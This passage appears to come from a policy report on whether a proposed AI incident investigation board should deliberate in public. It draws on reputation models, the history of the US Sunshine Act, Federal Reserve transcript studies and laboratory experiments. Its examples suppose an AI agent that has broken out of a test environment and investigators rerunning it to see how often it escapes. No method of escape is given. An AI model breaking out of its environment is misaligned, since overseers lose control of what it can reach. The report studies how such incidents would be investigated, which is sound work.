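Economists approach this question by assuming that experts want to look competent, then asking how they will act when outsiders can see more or less of their work. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between seeing what an expert decided and seeing how the decision turned out. In this model, the expert wants only to be thought competent, and nobody knows whether the expert is competent, not even the expert.

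In an AI version of Prat's numerical example, an agent has broken out of a test environment because of either a flaw in its training or a badly configured environment, and the two causes are equally likely. Half of all investigators are able. They always recognize a training flaw, but if the environment was at fault, they do no better than a coin toss. The other half guess in every case. An investigator then announces a verdict.

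The table gives the probability outsiders would assign to the investigator being able, assuming for now that investigators report honestly and outsiders eventually learn both a and x.

| Investigator's verdict (a) | Cause was a training flaw | Cause was the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Training flaw | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Environment | 0 | 1/2 |

An investigator who blames training looks at least as good as one who blames the environment, and sometimes much better, whatever the cause turns out to be. So investigators who privately suspect the environment will blame training anyway. The verdicts are then right only half the time, and because they are all the same, outsiders learn nothing about which investigators are competent.

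If outsiders learn only whether the verdict was right, they put the probability that an investigator is able at 3/5 after a correct verdict and 1/3 after a wrong one. Investigators look most able when they are right, so they report what they think and are right 5/8 of the time.

In Prat's setup, openness does harm because able investigators' skill is uneven. If they could also recognize a badly configured environment at least three times out of four, investigators would still report honestly under full openness. Openness would then help, because outsiders would learn more about whom to reappoint.

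An accident board fits Prat's model only in part. Its members deliberate together, while Prat's expert works alone. Board members presumably care about preventing the next accident as well as about their reputations. A board also has to publish its verdict, so it could conceal at most which member argued for what.

Prat's extension to cases where results seldom come to light fits incident investigations better than his basic model. In the model, fear of being proved wrong discourages experts from conforming. When outsiders rarely learn the truth, even a limited view of an expert's decisions can lead the expert to give the expected answer. Aviation boards often settle for a "probable" cause that nobody can later confirm, which makes live deliberation look risky on Prat's account. Some AI incidents may be easier to check. If the developer has preserved the model and its logs, other researchers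 could rerun the agent many times under the competing explanations and compare how often it escapes. They could not use reruns to check organizational causes, such as managers ignoring a warning at a meeting.

Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, show that letting the public see how decisions turn out can also leave it worse off when one kind of error does more harm than the other. An investigator might think there is a 30% chance that a dangerous flaw caused the breach. If missing the flaw would be disastrous, the board should recommend a fix. But an investigator who expects to be judged on how often their verdicts are correct has a reason to say that the flaw was probably not the cause and recommend nothing.

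### Judging a committee: Visser and Swank, and Levy

Visser and Swank's 2007 paper assumes that outsiders never find out the truth, which suits an accident board well. In the basic version, two members must decide whether to take some step that they would not take without good evidence, such as recommending that a developer withdraw a model. Each member is competent with probability π. A competent member always reads the evidence correctly, while an incompetent member's reading is no better than a coin toss.

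Competent members therefore always agree, so outsiders will treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is incompetent. Under Visser and Swank's assumptions, a member's reputation changes from π to π(1 + π)/(1 + π²) if outsiders learn that the two members read the evidence the same way, and to π/(1 + π) if they learn that the two differed. If π is 50%, agreement raises each member's reputation to 60% and disagreement lowers it to about 33%. Both members, including the one who was right, would rather hide a disagreement. Visser and Swank call this a united front.

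Members' concern for their reputations can distort the decision even if outsiders see only the outcome. The committee should recommend withdrawal only when both members' evidence supports it. Outsiders who expect it to follow that rule will infer from a withdrawal that the members agreed, and rate them at 60%. If the model stays in use, the members may have disagreed, and their rating drops to about 45%. Members who care enough about this gap will sometimes recommend withdrawal on mixed evidence. Those with the most reputation at stake have the strongest reason to exaggerate the evidence to their colleagues. Requiring unanimity helps if members cannot get away with exaggerating, because it gives the deciding vote to the member who cares least about reputation.

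Concern for reputation pushes Prat's expert towards the answer people expect from a clever person, but it pushes this committee towards the bold step. How a board's designer should correct for it therefore depends on what outsiders see.

Some of Visser and Swank's assumptions are doubtful for AI. Competent experts on AI agents often disagree, so an informed audience would not take a dissent as proof of incompetence. The two members in their model also speak at the same time, so neither can follow a senior colleague. NTSB members speak in turn and have a recognized way to dissent, the separate statement. They disagree on camera, though they negotiated the January 2026 probable cause privately before adopting it unanimously. This resembles the prediction in Swank and Visser (2008) that members of committees that must publish transcripts will arrange to talk beforehand.

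A later extension, *Committees as Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018), examines why members would prepare. In its model, members also want their colleagues to think well of them, and during discussion each can see whose views match. This gives them a strong reason to study the evidence, and a stronger one in larger committees. Outsiders who see only the final decision provide much less motivation, and almost none in a large committee, because one member's view rarely changes the result. An open meeting would presumably let outsiders judge individuals as colleagues do. But if one explanation looks much likelier from the start, members who worry about their colleagues' opinion may repeat it, even in a closed meeting.

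Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, considers voting rather than discussion. Members again want to appear able. When individual votes are secret, outsiders can judge members only by the group's decision, and Levy finds that members then conform to any existing bias. For instance, more of them vote against a reform when it needs a supermajority. Committees that reveal individual votes are more likely to accept reforms.

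Suppose an AI board needed four votes out of five to name a company's design choices as a cause. Secret voting would make the board more reluctant to do so, beyond the difficulty of finding four votes. Yet Levy also finds that secret votes with the right voting rule can lead to better decisions than open ones. The model assumes that members care about their careers, which would fit an AI board whose members hope for reappointment or a good job afterwards. It does not settle whether the discussion before the vote should be public, and a board could discuss in public and vote in secret, or the reverse.

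### Three investigators

To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from deference, suppose three investigators choose between two explanations of an incident by majority vote. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

Suppose a committee of three decides by majority vote, and each member independently has a 70% chance of being right. If they all say what they think, there is a 34.3% chance that all three are right (0.7³) and a 44.1% chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If even one member defers to whoever speaks first, those two votes make a majority, and the committee is right only as often as the first speaker, 70% of the time.

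Now suppose that meeting in public makes everyone prepare better, so that each is right 75% of the time.

| | Everyone speaks honestly | One or both colleagues defer to the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Each is right 70% of the time | 78.4% | 70% |
| Each is right 75% of the time | 84.4% | 75% |

Suppose a committee of three decides by majority vote, and each member independently reaches the right answer 70% of the time in private and 75% in public, because being watched makes them prepare better. If members vote honestly in both settings, the committee is right 78.4% of the time in private and 84.4% in public, a gain of 6 points. If they vote honestly in private but always defer to one member in public, the public committee is right only 75% of the time, 3.4 points less than the private one. To make up for full deference, preparation would have to raise each member's accuracy from 70%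 to 78.4%.

Real committees will fall somewhere between these cases. If the closed group is always honest, the open one does better as long as deference decides fewer than about 64% of its cases. Deference reaches that level when each of the two colleagues independently defers about 40% of the time. If members defer just as much in private, as Kennedy's advisers seem to have done, the open meeting is right 75% of the time and the closed one 70%.

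The numbers probably overstate the benefit of closed discussion, because they assume that investigators make independent mistakes. Members of a board usually work from one staff draft and tend to share its errors. The more their errors overlap, the less they gain by pooling opinions, and so the less closed discussion helps. A larger board, however, has more to lose by following one member. If five independent members are each right 70% of the time, an honest majority vote is right 83.7% of the time, so following one member would lower their accuracy by almost 14 points.

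The answer therefore depends on whether an audience improves preparation more than it increases deference. The models assume the sizes of these two effects, so they have to be measured. Accident boards are a poor place to do this because nobody can say for certain how often a board is right. Experiments can use problems with known answers, and field studies can compare what committee members said before and after their meetings became public.

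## Did the US open-meetings law push real discussion elsewhere?

The Sunshine Act pushed real discussion out of meetings at many agencies, at least partly. Agency members from both parties have complained about this for four decades, and many agencies settle most of their business in writing. It is much harder to establish whether their decisions got worse.

The Act leaves members four lawful ways to avoid a real discussion in public. They can vote in writing, talk in groups smaller than a quorum, negotiate through their staff, or settle a matter by any of these means and then read prepared statements at the open meeting.

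### What agencies told researchers

*Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984), a set of ACUS recommendations to agencies and Congress, was based on a study of the Act's effects that David Welborn, William Lyons and Larry Thomas did for ACUS in the early 1980s. ACUS concluded that members did less than before to test and shape each other's views as a group. They had become reluctant to discuss certain important matters, and in some agencies they had turned to one-to-one talks, memos, messages through staff and written votes. ACUS thought this strengthened the chair and the staff at the expense of the other members. Congress had expected any inhibition to fade as members adjusted, but ACUS found that it had not.

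ACUS gave no figures in the recommendation for how many officials held these views, and it acknowledged that there was no generally accepted standard for measuring the quality of decisions under the Act. Members of the public complained to ACUS that agencies closed meetings on legal technicalities, and that people who attended open meetings often lacked the documents or explanation they needed to follow the discussion.

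Congress's auditors at GAO then checked whether selected agencies had obeyed the law in 47 meetings held in 1986 (*Information Disclosure*, 1988). Of these, 43 met the notice requirements, 46 had properly recorded votes to close and 45 had the chief lawyer's certificate. Compliance was good, but the auditors could examine only discussions that the agencies had treated as meetings.

The next review began after Steven Wallman, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and commissioners from other agencies wrote to ACUS in 1995 to request it. According to Hernandez, in *Revamping Of Federal Sunshine Act Halted*, they argued that limits on private meetings discouraged "open and creative discussion of issues" and led agencies to use inefficient procedures to avoid the Act. They did not want Congress to repeal it. ACUS set up a special committee, which met commissioners and journalists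 and held a public hearing that September.

The committee agreed that the Act needed adjusting and proposed that Congress run a pilot program in which members could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five working days. In exchange, participating agencies would stop using written votes on important substantive matters and hold regular open meetings, where members could address what they had discussed in private. Congress ended ACUS's funding before the full conference could vote on the proposal.

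After reopening, ACUS returned to the subject in 2014 with a study by Reeve Bull. Of 32 agencies that answered a survey, 14 said they decided more than 75% of their matters by notation (written vote). Officials repeated many of the old frustrations, including uncertainty about whether they could brainstorm together, but said they could generally do their work under the existing rules. In Recommendation 2014-2, ACUS asked agencies to publish the results of written votes and to explain what kinds of business they did outside open meetings. It did not ask Congress to restrict written voting, because it thought a ban would disrupt the agencies' work. It remained interested in the 1995 pilot, which would have produced evidence from an actual change in the rules.

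Better counts would help, but nobody collects them regularly any more. Agencies had to send Congress an annual report on their meetings until May 2000, when the requirement ended under a law that eliminated many periodic reports, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

### How each route works

Of the ways discussion could have moved out of open meetings, written voting is the easiest to measure but also to misread. A survey that counts matters gives a minor license the same weight as a major rule, so an agency that decides 80% of its matters on paper may be saving its meetings for the 20% that deserve them. Nobody measured the share of matters decided on paper before 1976, and some agencies presumably voted that way then too.

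However, written voting can replace discussion. The Assassination Records Review Board was a temporary body that Congress created to release government files on President Kennedy's murder. In 1995 its members had to decide whether to publish draft rules on open meetings for public comment. They received a form, the Assassination Records Review Board's *Issuance of Proposed Sunshine Act Regulations* (1995), on which to choose an option and sign. It included a warning not to "deliberate" on the choice while three or more of them were together.

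One-to-one talks are slower than a meeting. On a five-member board, a member who wants to change a draft finding can speak to each of the four others in turn, but if the third suggests better wording, the member has to go back to the first two. No conversation includes everybody, so an objection that would have changed three minds in a meeting may reach only one person.

Even this is impossible on a three-member board with a quorum of two, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears disputes over workplace safety citations. Its former deputy general counsel, who worked there before and after the Act, described the change for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Commissioners used to visit or call each other about a draft opinion, but after the Act they sent staff lawyers to do so. The former counsel objects that the President nominates commissioners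 for their own training and experience, yet the law sidelines them in their own deliberations.

Vacancies can create the same problem on a larger board if its quorum shrinks with its membership. A fixed quorum avoids this, but vacancies can then leave the board unable to act. The FCC needs three members to act. In June 2025 two resignations left it with two, as Cooley's *FCC About to Have Only Two Commissioners (Less Than a Quorum)* (2025) explained, and it could not conduct commission-level business until the Senate confirmed a third. Congress would have to choose between these quorum rules when setting up an AI board, and the members' freedom to talk to each other would depend on its choice.

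The FCC is also the usual example of a scripted meeting. About once a month, its commissioners read prepared statements in public and vote. According to InternetNews' *The toxic effect of the Sunshine Act*, Henry Geller, a former head of the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, compared these meetings to kabuki, a highly stylized Japanese theater. He said they were available online but not worth watching.

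### The FCC's campaign for private talks

FCC commissioners have argued for private talks more persistently than those of any other agency. In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee (FCC, 2005), the FCC's Republican chairman, Michael Powell, and a Democratic commissioner, Michael Copps, asked Congress to permit closed deliberations "in appropriate circumstances". They wrote that they relied on written messages, staff and one-to-one meetings, and that some decisions were less well informed and less well explained as a result. They gave no example of such a decision. They also argued that the public would lose little, because other laws already require agencies to explain their reasons.

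Congress repeatedly considered letting FCC commissioners meet privately. Even Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that campaigns for openness in communications policy, backed an early bill from Representative Bart Stupak in *Stupak Bill Would Promote More Honest Decisionmaking at the FCC*, provided that the commission documented private meetings in detail. Representatives Anna Eshoo, John Shimkus and Mike Doyle then introduced the FCC Collaboration Act, which would have let three or more commissioners talk privately if they took no official action and each party had a member present. The three Democrats who then made up the majority could not have met alone, as Next TV noted in *Reps Introduce Federal Communications Commission Collaboration Act*.

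The sponsors tried again in the next Congress, this time with a Senate version from Amy Klobuchar and Dean Heller, according to Next TV's *Bills to Allow FCC Commissioners to Meet Privately Reintroduced*. Eshoo revived the bill in 2015, complaining that commissioners had to negotiate through staff. Next TV's *Eshoo Reintroduces FCC Collaboration Bill* (2015) lists the bill's conditions. The House took up a wider package of FCC reforms in 2017. None of these bills became law.

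*Increasing Public Engagement and Transparency at the FCC* (Levin, 2020) proposed that the FCC hold a second open meeting each month, at which staff would present major items before commissioners had to vote on them. This would need no legislation, and the public would hear about a proposal while commissioners could still change it. The plan would do less for a commissioner who wants to raise a half-formed doubt in private.

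Congress did let other agencies hold private discussions. The NTSB received its exception in 2018, and the Surface Transportation Board already had one. Under 46 C.F.R. § 503.84, the Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, has nearly the same terms. These exceptions give members the privacy that the 1995 committee proposed but omit most of what it wanted in return.

| | The 1995 pilot proposal | The exceptions now in force |
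|---|---|---|
| Voting in private | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Account for the public | Detailed summary within five working days | Attendance list and summary, normally within two business days |
| Written votes on important matters | Participants give them up | No new limit |
| Regular open meetings | Required where practicable | No new duty |
| Duration | Five to seven years | No end date |

The summaries can be very thin. In June 2025 the three members of the Surface Transportation Board met privately with 17 staff to discuss lawyers' ideas for streamlining the board's procedures. *Listening Sessions Regarding Board Processes and Procedures* (Cooper, 2025), the public summary, is one paragraph long and has only one sentence about the discussion itself. Members have also used the exception for substantive matters. *Rate Reform Task Force Recommendations* (Keats, 2019) covers a staff briefing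 on changing how the board reviews railroad rates.

Most of these exceptions depend on a member of the other party being present to object if private talks go too far. That safeguard looks weaker since the June 2026 Slaughter ruling ended removal protections. Levin (2026), in *The Particular Dangers of Slaughters Impact on the FCC*, asks whether the President could now remove every Democrat from the FCC, as happened at the Federal Trade Commission. The Maritime Commission's rule requires a member from each party only if members of more than one party are serving, so if a president left one party's seats empty, the remaining members could meet privately with no one from the other party present. The same could happen on Senator Markey's AI board, since a cap on one party's seats does not guarantee that the others will be filled.

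### How far to trust the testimony

Most of the people who say the Act damages discussion are those whose discussions it exposes, and they would probably prefer privacy whether or not it improved their decisions. But their evidence is somewhat more credible because Republicans and Democrats agree on it, and because Public Knowledge, which usually wants more disclosure, accepted it too. Even the press organizations that opposed reform in 1995 did not dispute that members were reluctant to have substantive discussions in public. The claim that discussion moved elsewhere is therefore fairly secure.

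The evidence that the law caused the FCC's troubles is weaker. An official who joined the FCC in 1979, writing for Public Knowledge, recalled that the commission then met almost every week, sometimes twice, even though the Act was already in force. Chairman Charles Ferris loved debate. Commissioners once spent four and a half hours of a meeting on a major decision about computer services, questioning staff and adjusting the decision as they went. Staff who disagreed with a draft could circulate a rival paper. The official also described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as collegial under one chairman and dysfunctional under another. If meetings differed this much under the same law, the chair must matter a good deal. The official accepted that the Act could still be one cause of the FCC's problems.

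Researchers have rarely had a proper comparison group. A good study would follow similar agencies, some under the Act and some not, or measure the same agency before and after a change. The safety commission's former lawyer gives a before-and-after account, but it rests on one person's memory. Researchers could use the newer exceptions to make a better comparison, by counting written votes and dissents and measuring the length of open meetings at the NTSB or the Surface Transportation Board before and after Congress relaxed the rule. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

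Computer simulation cannot fill the gap. Tansey, in *How Decision-Making Fails Under the Sunshine Laws*, modeled a group of people trying to persuade each other and found that opening the process to outsiders made agreement less likely. That result depends on how the simulated members respond to openness, which is the point in dispute. Less agreement may also be good if members would otherwise have agreed on a mistake.

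A drop in meetings doesn't prove that decisions suffered, either. A commissioner who has to write a memo may think harder than one who speaks off the cuff, and the memo leaves a record. But a memo doesn't let several people respond at once, so a weak assumption may survive because each reader expects somebody else to question it.

### Would stricter enforcement help?

Open-government advocates answer that officials should obey the law instead of asking Congress to loosen it. At the 1995 hearing, Reginald Stuart, then president of the Society of Professional Journalists, blamed people who "don't want to respect the law". Lucy Dalglish, a lawyer who also testified for the press, said the proposed changes would "gut the core" of the Act. In its *National Open Government Survey*, the National Freedom of Information Coalition and its partners make a similar case about state and local government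 and call for better training, more public education and stronger penalties.

The evidence behind this position is also partisan. In the NFOIC (2013) survey of about 61 people involved in open-government work, some 36% thought officials' compliance had declined in recent years and 16% thought it had improved. The question covered public records as well as meetings, and the respondents included people who campaign for access or depend on it for their work. Their answers concern whether officials broke the law, not whether discussion moved elsewhere legally.

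Enforcement has been weak at the federal level. In July 2025 an investment firm, Azoria Capital, asked a court to open a meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve body that sets interest rates. Judge Beryl Howell refused, and the meeting was closed to the public, CNN (2025) reported. Her reason was that the committee is not an "agency" under the Act, according to Mitchell (2025), in *Pro-Trump Investment Firm to Escalate Battle With Fed*. However, the Federal Reserve's board of governors, which was meeting jointly with the committee, is an agency. After the firm pressed the point, the Federal Reserve revealed which governors had voted to close the meeting, but nothing about what happened in it.

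But stronger penalties would not stop written votes or talks between pairs, because both are legal. Legislators would have to ban them. Florida's law partly does this by covering any two members of a local board who discuss business likely to come before it. At the federal safety commission, where two members make a quorum, a similar restriction has applied for decades, and members responded by sending their lawyers to talk instead. Banning one way of avoiding open meetings can lead members to use another, and talks between staff are harder for outsiders to trace than talks between members. The 1995 bargain avoided some of this by giving members a legal place to talk privately before limiting their written votes.

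### From rule-makers to fact-finders

Most of the evidence comes from commissions that write rules or license companies. An FCC commissioner who cannot meet colleagues privately loses, among other things, the chance to trade concessions and build a majority. An investigation board has less need for such deals, and a compromise between two explanations of an accident may be factually wrong in a way that a compromise on spectrum policy is not. But losing colleagues' expertise matters at least as much to investigators as to commissioners. On an AI board, a computer security specialist might see that a colleague had misread an agent's log, and it would help if the other three members heard the explanation too.

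ACUS's 1984 finding that staff gained influence may also apply more strongly to investigation boards. Members start from a draft that staff have worked on for months, and members of an AI board may understand the technical evidence less well than the staff do. If members can consult each other only in pairs but can all consult the staff, the staff's explanation has an advantage before anyone debates it.

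The workplace safety commission resembles an investigation board more closely because it weighs disputed facts in individual cases. Whenever two members wanted to discuss a draft opinion, the discussion counted as another meeting, which the commission had to announce and vote to close. The burden was this procedure rather than an audience, because the commission can lawfully close its meetings on those cases and routinely does. An AI board that did not judge guilt could seldom use the same exemption, so its members would face an audience as well as the paperwork.

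The Assassination Records Review Board, which handled the Kennedy records, had to settle a similar question in 1998 while preparing its final report. A legal memo advised the board that any meeting about the report would have to be open unless a specific exemption applied. The memo's author asked officials at several other agencies how to close a discussion of a draft, and none could offer a legal basis.

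The NTSB's January 2026 meeting on the midair collision near Washington suggests that the open-meetings law doesn't always push all real discussion out of public view. Members had settled the probable cause privately beforehand, but they debated and changed several other findings and recommendations in public.

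## What happened when other committees were opened to view?

When committees became more open, their members generally prepared more and argued less. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, where members brought more data to meetings, asked fewer questions and disagreed with the chairman less often. Researchers still disagree about whether openness helped the committee, although the newest study estimates that members' recommendations became more accurate. In legislatures, publicity has had little measurable effect, except on some delegates in Vietnam, who spoke less.

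Unlike the complaints about the Sunshine Act, these studies include comparisons. Some follow the same people before and after the rules changed. Others compare people who received extra publicity with similar people who did not.

### A surprise at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meets about eight times a year to set US interest rates. A full committee has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at each meeting.

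Staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had typed up the recordings first and kept the transcripts. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) recounts that the Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay and formally adopted the same rule for new ones in February 1995, though members had expected this since late 1993.

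This is unusually good material for a study because members had not asked for the change and most did not expect it, so the older transcripts record what they said when they thought no outsider would read it. The committee already published minutes that summarized the discussion without attributing views to individual members. The transcripts added members' names and exact words. Greenspan had warned Congress that members would stop airing half-formed ideas, leaving "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

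### Fewer voiced disagreements

The FOMC's official votes reveal little about what members think, because most members who disagree with the chair vote with him anyway. Meade (2005) therefore used the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member agreed, during the discussion, with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Across the 1,205 opinions recorded, voting members disagreed 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time. *The FOMC*, Meade's article, gives the official dissent rate as 7.5%.

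Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this kind of record to compare discussions from 72 meetings, held before and after members knew about the transcripts. Once they knew, members became less likely to voice disagreement about interest rates. In their 2004 working paper, Meade and Stasavage report the same for opinions about the committee's "bias", its view of which way rates would probably move next.

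Meade and Stasavage had no comparison group, since the new rule covered the whole committee at once. Disagreement could also have fallen because the economy was calmer, or because Greenspan's colleagues had come to trust his judgment. Dissent can change a good deal even when the publication rule stays the same. Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond Fed, counted 0.70 formal dissents per meeting under Janet Yellen and 0.31 under Jerome Powell, although the five-year rule applied to both.

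A longer record supports the finding, however. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examines 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, taking into account the inflation, unemployment and growth forecasts that members had. It counts a member as disagreeing if they wanted a rate at least a quarter of a point away from the chair's. Before the change, governors disagreed 29% of the time. Afterward, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and about 4 among regional presidents.

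### More data, fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues wanted to know whether publicity also made members work harder. One of them, Andrea Prat, had earlier built the model in which an expert gives the verdict that clever people are expected to give. The team used software to analyze what members said in the four years before and after the change, focusing on the 19 who were serving when the news broke.

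They analyzed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first part, members described the state of the economy, which they had been studying for weeks, and Greenspan said little. In the second part, Greenspan proposed a policy and members responded. Better preparation should therefore show up mainly in the first part and conformity in the second.

Some of their measures are counts of words, statements, questions and numbers. For the others, they used software that groups words into topics, such as inflation or trade, and estimates how much of a member's speech concerned each one. They also worked out which topics were associated with the disagreements Meade had noted by hand, and used that pattern to estimate how likely each member was to agree with Greenspan at a given meeting.

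The table shows the average change for all members after November 1993 and how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed.

| | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Newcomers' extra change, economic discussion | Newcomers' extra change, policy discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | +30% | No clear change | No clear change |
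| Statements | No clear change | −16% | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% | No clear change | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

In the policy discussion, members made fewer but longer speeches, with more figures in them and fewer questions.

The averages have the same weakness as the earlier study, because other changes in those years could explain them. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks. Hansen and colleagues therefore rely mainly on evidence from the newcomers. A recession affects every member, but newcomers have more to gain or lose when their words are published, because outsiders are still forming opinions of them.

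Newcomers did react more. In the economic discussion, they cited more data and covered topics that differed more from their colleagues'. In the policy discussion, they spoke less often and covered a narrower range of topics. The estimated probability that they agreed with Greenspan rose by about 3.5% relative to their more experienced colleagues.

The result on agreement is the weakest of these. Across the whole committee, estimated agreement with Greenspan did not change. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the newcomer comparison with Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agreement result was not statistically significant either when the software sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40.

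As a check, they also repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990. Nearly all the effects disappeared, as they should have. But newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion came out at 47.5%, almost the same as the real result. That estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero, and Hansen and colleagues attributed it to noise, but it is still a reason for some caution about the preparation effect.

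### Did newcomers become more influential?

Newcomers seemed to bring more to the meeting but also to hold more back. To find out which mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence, reasoning that if members have something useful to say, their colleagues will start talking about it too. They adapted PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which ranks a page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. In their version, a member scores highly if high-scoring colleagues later take up the same topics. One score tracked influence from a meeting's economic discussion to its policy discussion, and another tracked it from one meeting's policy discussion to the next meeting's.

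After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to experienced members. Within a meeting, their influence on the whole committee rose by 2% to 7%, depending on how Hansen and colleagues measured similarity. From one meeting to the next, their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. The researchers concluded that publicity had improved preparation at least as much as it had increased conformity. Colleagues would have had little reason to follow newcomers who mostly repeated what others said.

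The increase from one meeting to the next may come from newcomers copying Greenspan. In the policy discussion, newcomers had moved towards the topics their colleagues were already discussing. If Greenspan returned to those topics at the next meeting, newcomers who had only copied him would appear to have influenced him. The score within a meeting mostly avoids this problem, because newcomers give their views on the economy before Greenspan makes his proposal, but it provides only weak evidence that they influenced him.

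The transcripts may also miss deliberation that took place outside the recorded meetings. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, recalled that the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which policy he was leaning towards. Meyer's account does not show whether these visits began because of the transcripts. When Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional presidents, whom the chairman apparently did not visit, the main results became stronger, so the visits probably don't explain why members spoke differently.

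### Were the recommendations any better?

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not prove that monetary policy improved. Iaryczower and colleagues tried to find out whether it did. Because there is no direct way to check whether an interest-rate recommendation was correct, they built a statistical model in which the economy is either in a boom, when rates should be higher, or in a recession, when rates should be lower. Each member has imperfect information about the state of the economy, leans towards higher or lower rates, and cares to some degree about being seen as an expert. The researchers estimated these traits from members' recommendations before and after 1993.

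They then estimated how often members would have been right if their discussions had been all public or all private from 1970 to 2008. Publicity made recommendations more accurate in recessions and less accurate in booms. After allowing for how likely recessions and booms were, they found that members were right more often when their discussions were public.

Better preparation could not explain this gain, because the model does not include preparation. Members who habitually favored high or low rates toned down that preference, because a real expert would not have one. This mattered more than any pressure to conform. An AI incident board might gain in the same way if it included both a former employee of an AI company and a longtime critic of the industry.

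These results depend heavily on the model, which reduces policy to two options and the economy to two states. Its assumptions also determine which recommendations count as correct. It predicts about 70% of members' actual recommendations. Someone who worries much more about inflation than recession might prefer the private committee, since it did better in booms.

Publicity also made regional presidents pay more attention to conditions in their own regions. After 1993, a typical president disagreed with the chair 29% of the time when unemployment in the president's region was three points below the national rate, and almost never when it was about three points above. This link was not significant before 1993. In the model, bigger differences between regions lead to more errors when the discussion is public but have no effect when it is private. An AI board with seats reserved for industry,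 labor or consumer groups could face a similar problem, because each member's constituency would be watching.

### A randomized test in Vietnam

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports a randomized experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly. An online newspaper published a page about each delegate in a random sample, showing what the delegate had asked government ministers in the assembly's question sessions. The sessions were not secret to begin with, so the experiment tested the effect of extra publicity.

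On average, the pages did not change how delegates performed. But delegates with a page spoke less if they came from provinces where more people used the Internet, and they were less likely to be re-elected. The researchers argue that an authoritarian parliament gives delegates a place to complain as long as they don't threaten the regime, and that publicity makes complaining riskier.

Anderson disputed their conclusion in *Sunshine Works*, a World Bank working paper. The main comparison between the two random groups found no effect, and the harm appeared only when the researchers took Internet use into account. Doing so is reasonable, because a web page brings little publicity where few people can read it. But it leaves fewer delegates to compare, and the more ways researchers divide a sample, the more likely they are to find an effect by chance.

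### Open meetings in US state legislatures

US states adopted open-meetings laws at different times. Several legislatures later exempted themselves, although city councils and school boards still had to meet in public. *Does Transparency Inhibit Political Compromise?* (Harden and Kirkland, 2020) used these differences in timing to test whether openness makes it harder for legislators to reach a deal. The outcomes measured were how many bills passed, whether budgets were late, how far apart the parties were, how loyally members voted with their party, and whether spending changed gradually or in jumps.

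They found almost no effect on any of these. The average legislature in their data considered 2,147 bills a year, and the largest drop consistent with their main estimates would be only about 107 fewer bills passed a year.

The evidence is stronger for some outcomes than for others. Harden and Kirkland counted any effect smaller than half a standard deviation as negligible, which is a generous threshold, and for spending they could not rule out a larger effect. Their data on polarization and party loyalty begin in 1993 and 1995, after almost every state that would adopt an open-meetings law had done so. Those results therefore depend mainly on the legislatures that later exempted themselves, which may differ from the others in ways that affect compromise. Harden and Kirkland tried several statistical methods to deal with this and got similar results.

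The study is good evidence that openness did not bring legislatures to a halt. It doesn't show what legislators said to each other or whether they moved their bargaining into private offices, since budgets could have passed on time either way. It also provides little evidence about accuracy.

Kirkland and Harden later found, in *The Illusion of Accountability*, that open meetings did not change how legislators behaved or help citizens influence them, but that open legislatures were associated with more organized interest groups. According to Notre Dame News' *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups not citizenry*, public policy matched public opinion equally well whether meetings were open or closed. The developers' lawyers and lobbyists might likewise be the most regular viewers of an AI board's meetings, and could learn which members to persuade.

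### Committees in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer and can check whether a committee finds it. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) had volunteers form committees, discuss a decision and vote. Members had private information, some had better information than others, and all had a reason to want outsiders to think them competent. Outsiders saw only the decision of some committees, the decision and each member's vote for others, and the decision, votes and discussion for a third group.

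Committee members pooled their information less well when outsiders could see more, both in the discussion and in the vote, and open committees' error rates differed sharply from those of secret ones. But members were more honest in front of outsiders than the researchers' theory predicted.

Openness does harm here because it discourages less informed members from admitting what they don't know. Suppose one member of three knows which of two answers is right and the other two can only guess. In private, the two say so, and the committee is always right. If they bluff and vote for their guesses because people are watching, the committee is wrong whenever both guess wrong, a quarter of the time. An AI board could easily be in this position if only one or two of its members can interpret an agent's logs.

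The experiment could not show whether an audience makes members prepare better, because the researchers gave the members their information. It therefore tests the main drawback of openness but leaves out one of its main benefits.

### What delay, anonymity and career concerns change

| Study | What became public | Audience | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meade and Stasavage | Fed transcripts with names | Anyone | Five years | Members voiced fewer disagreements |
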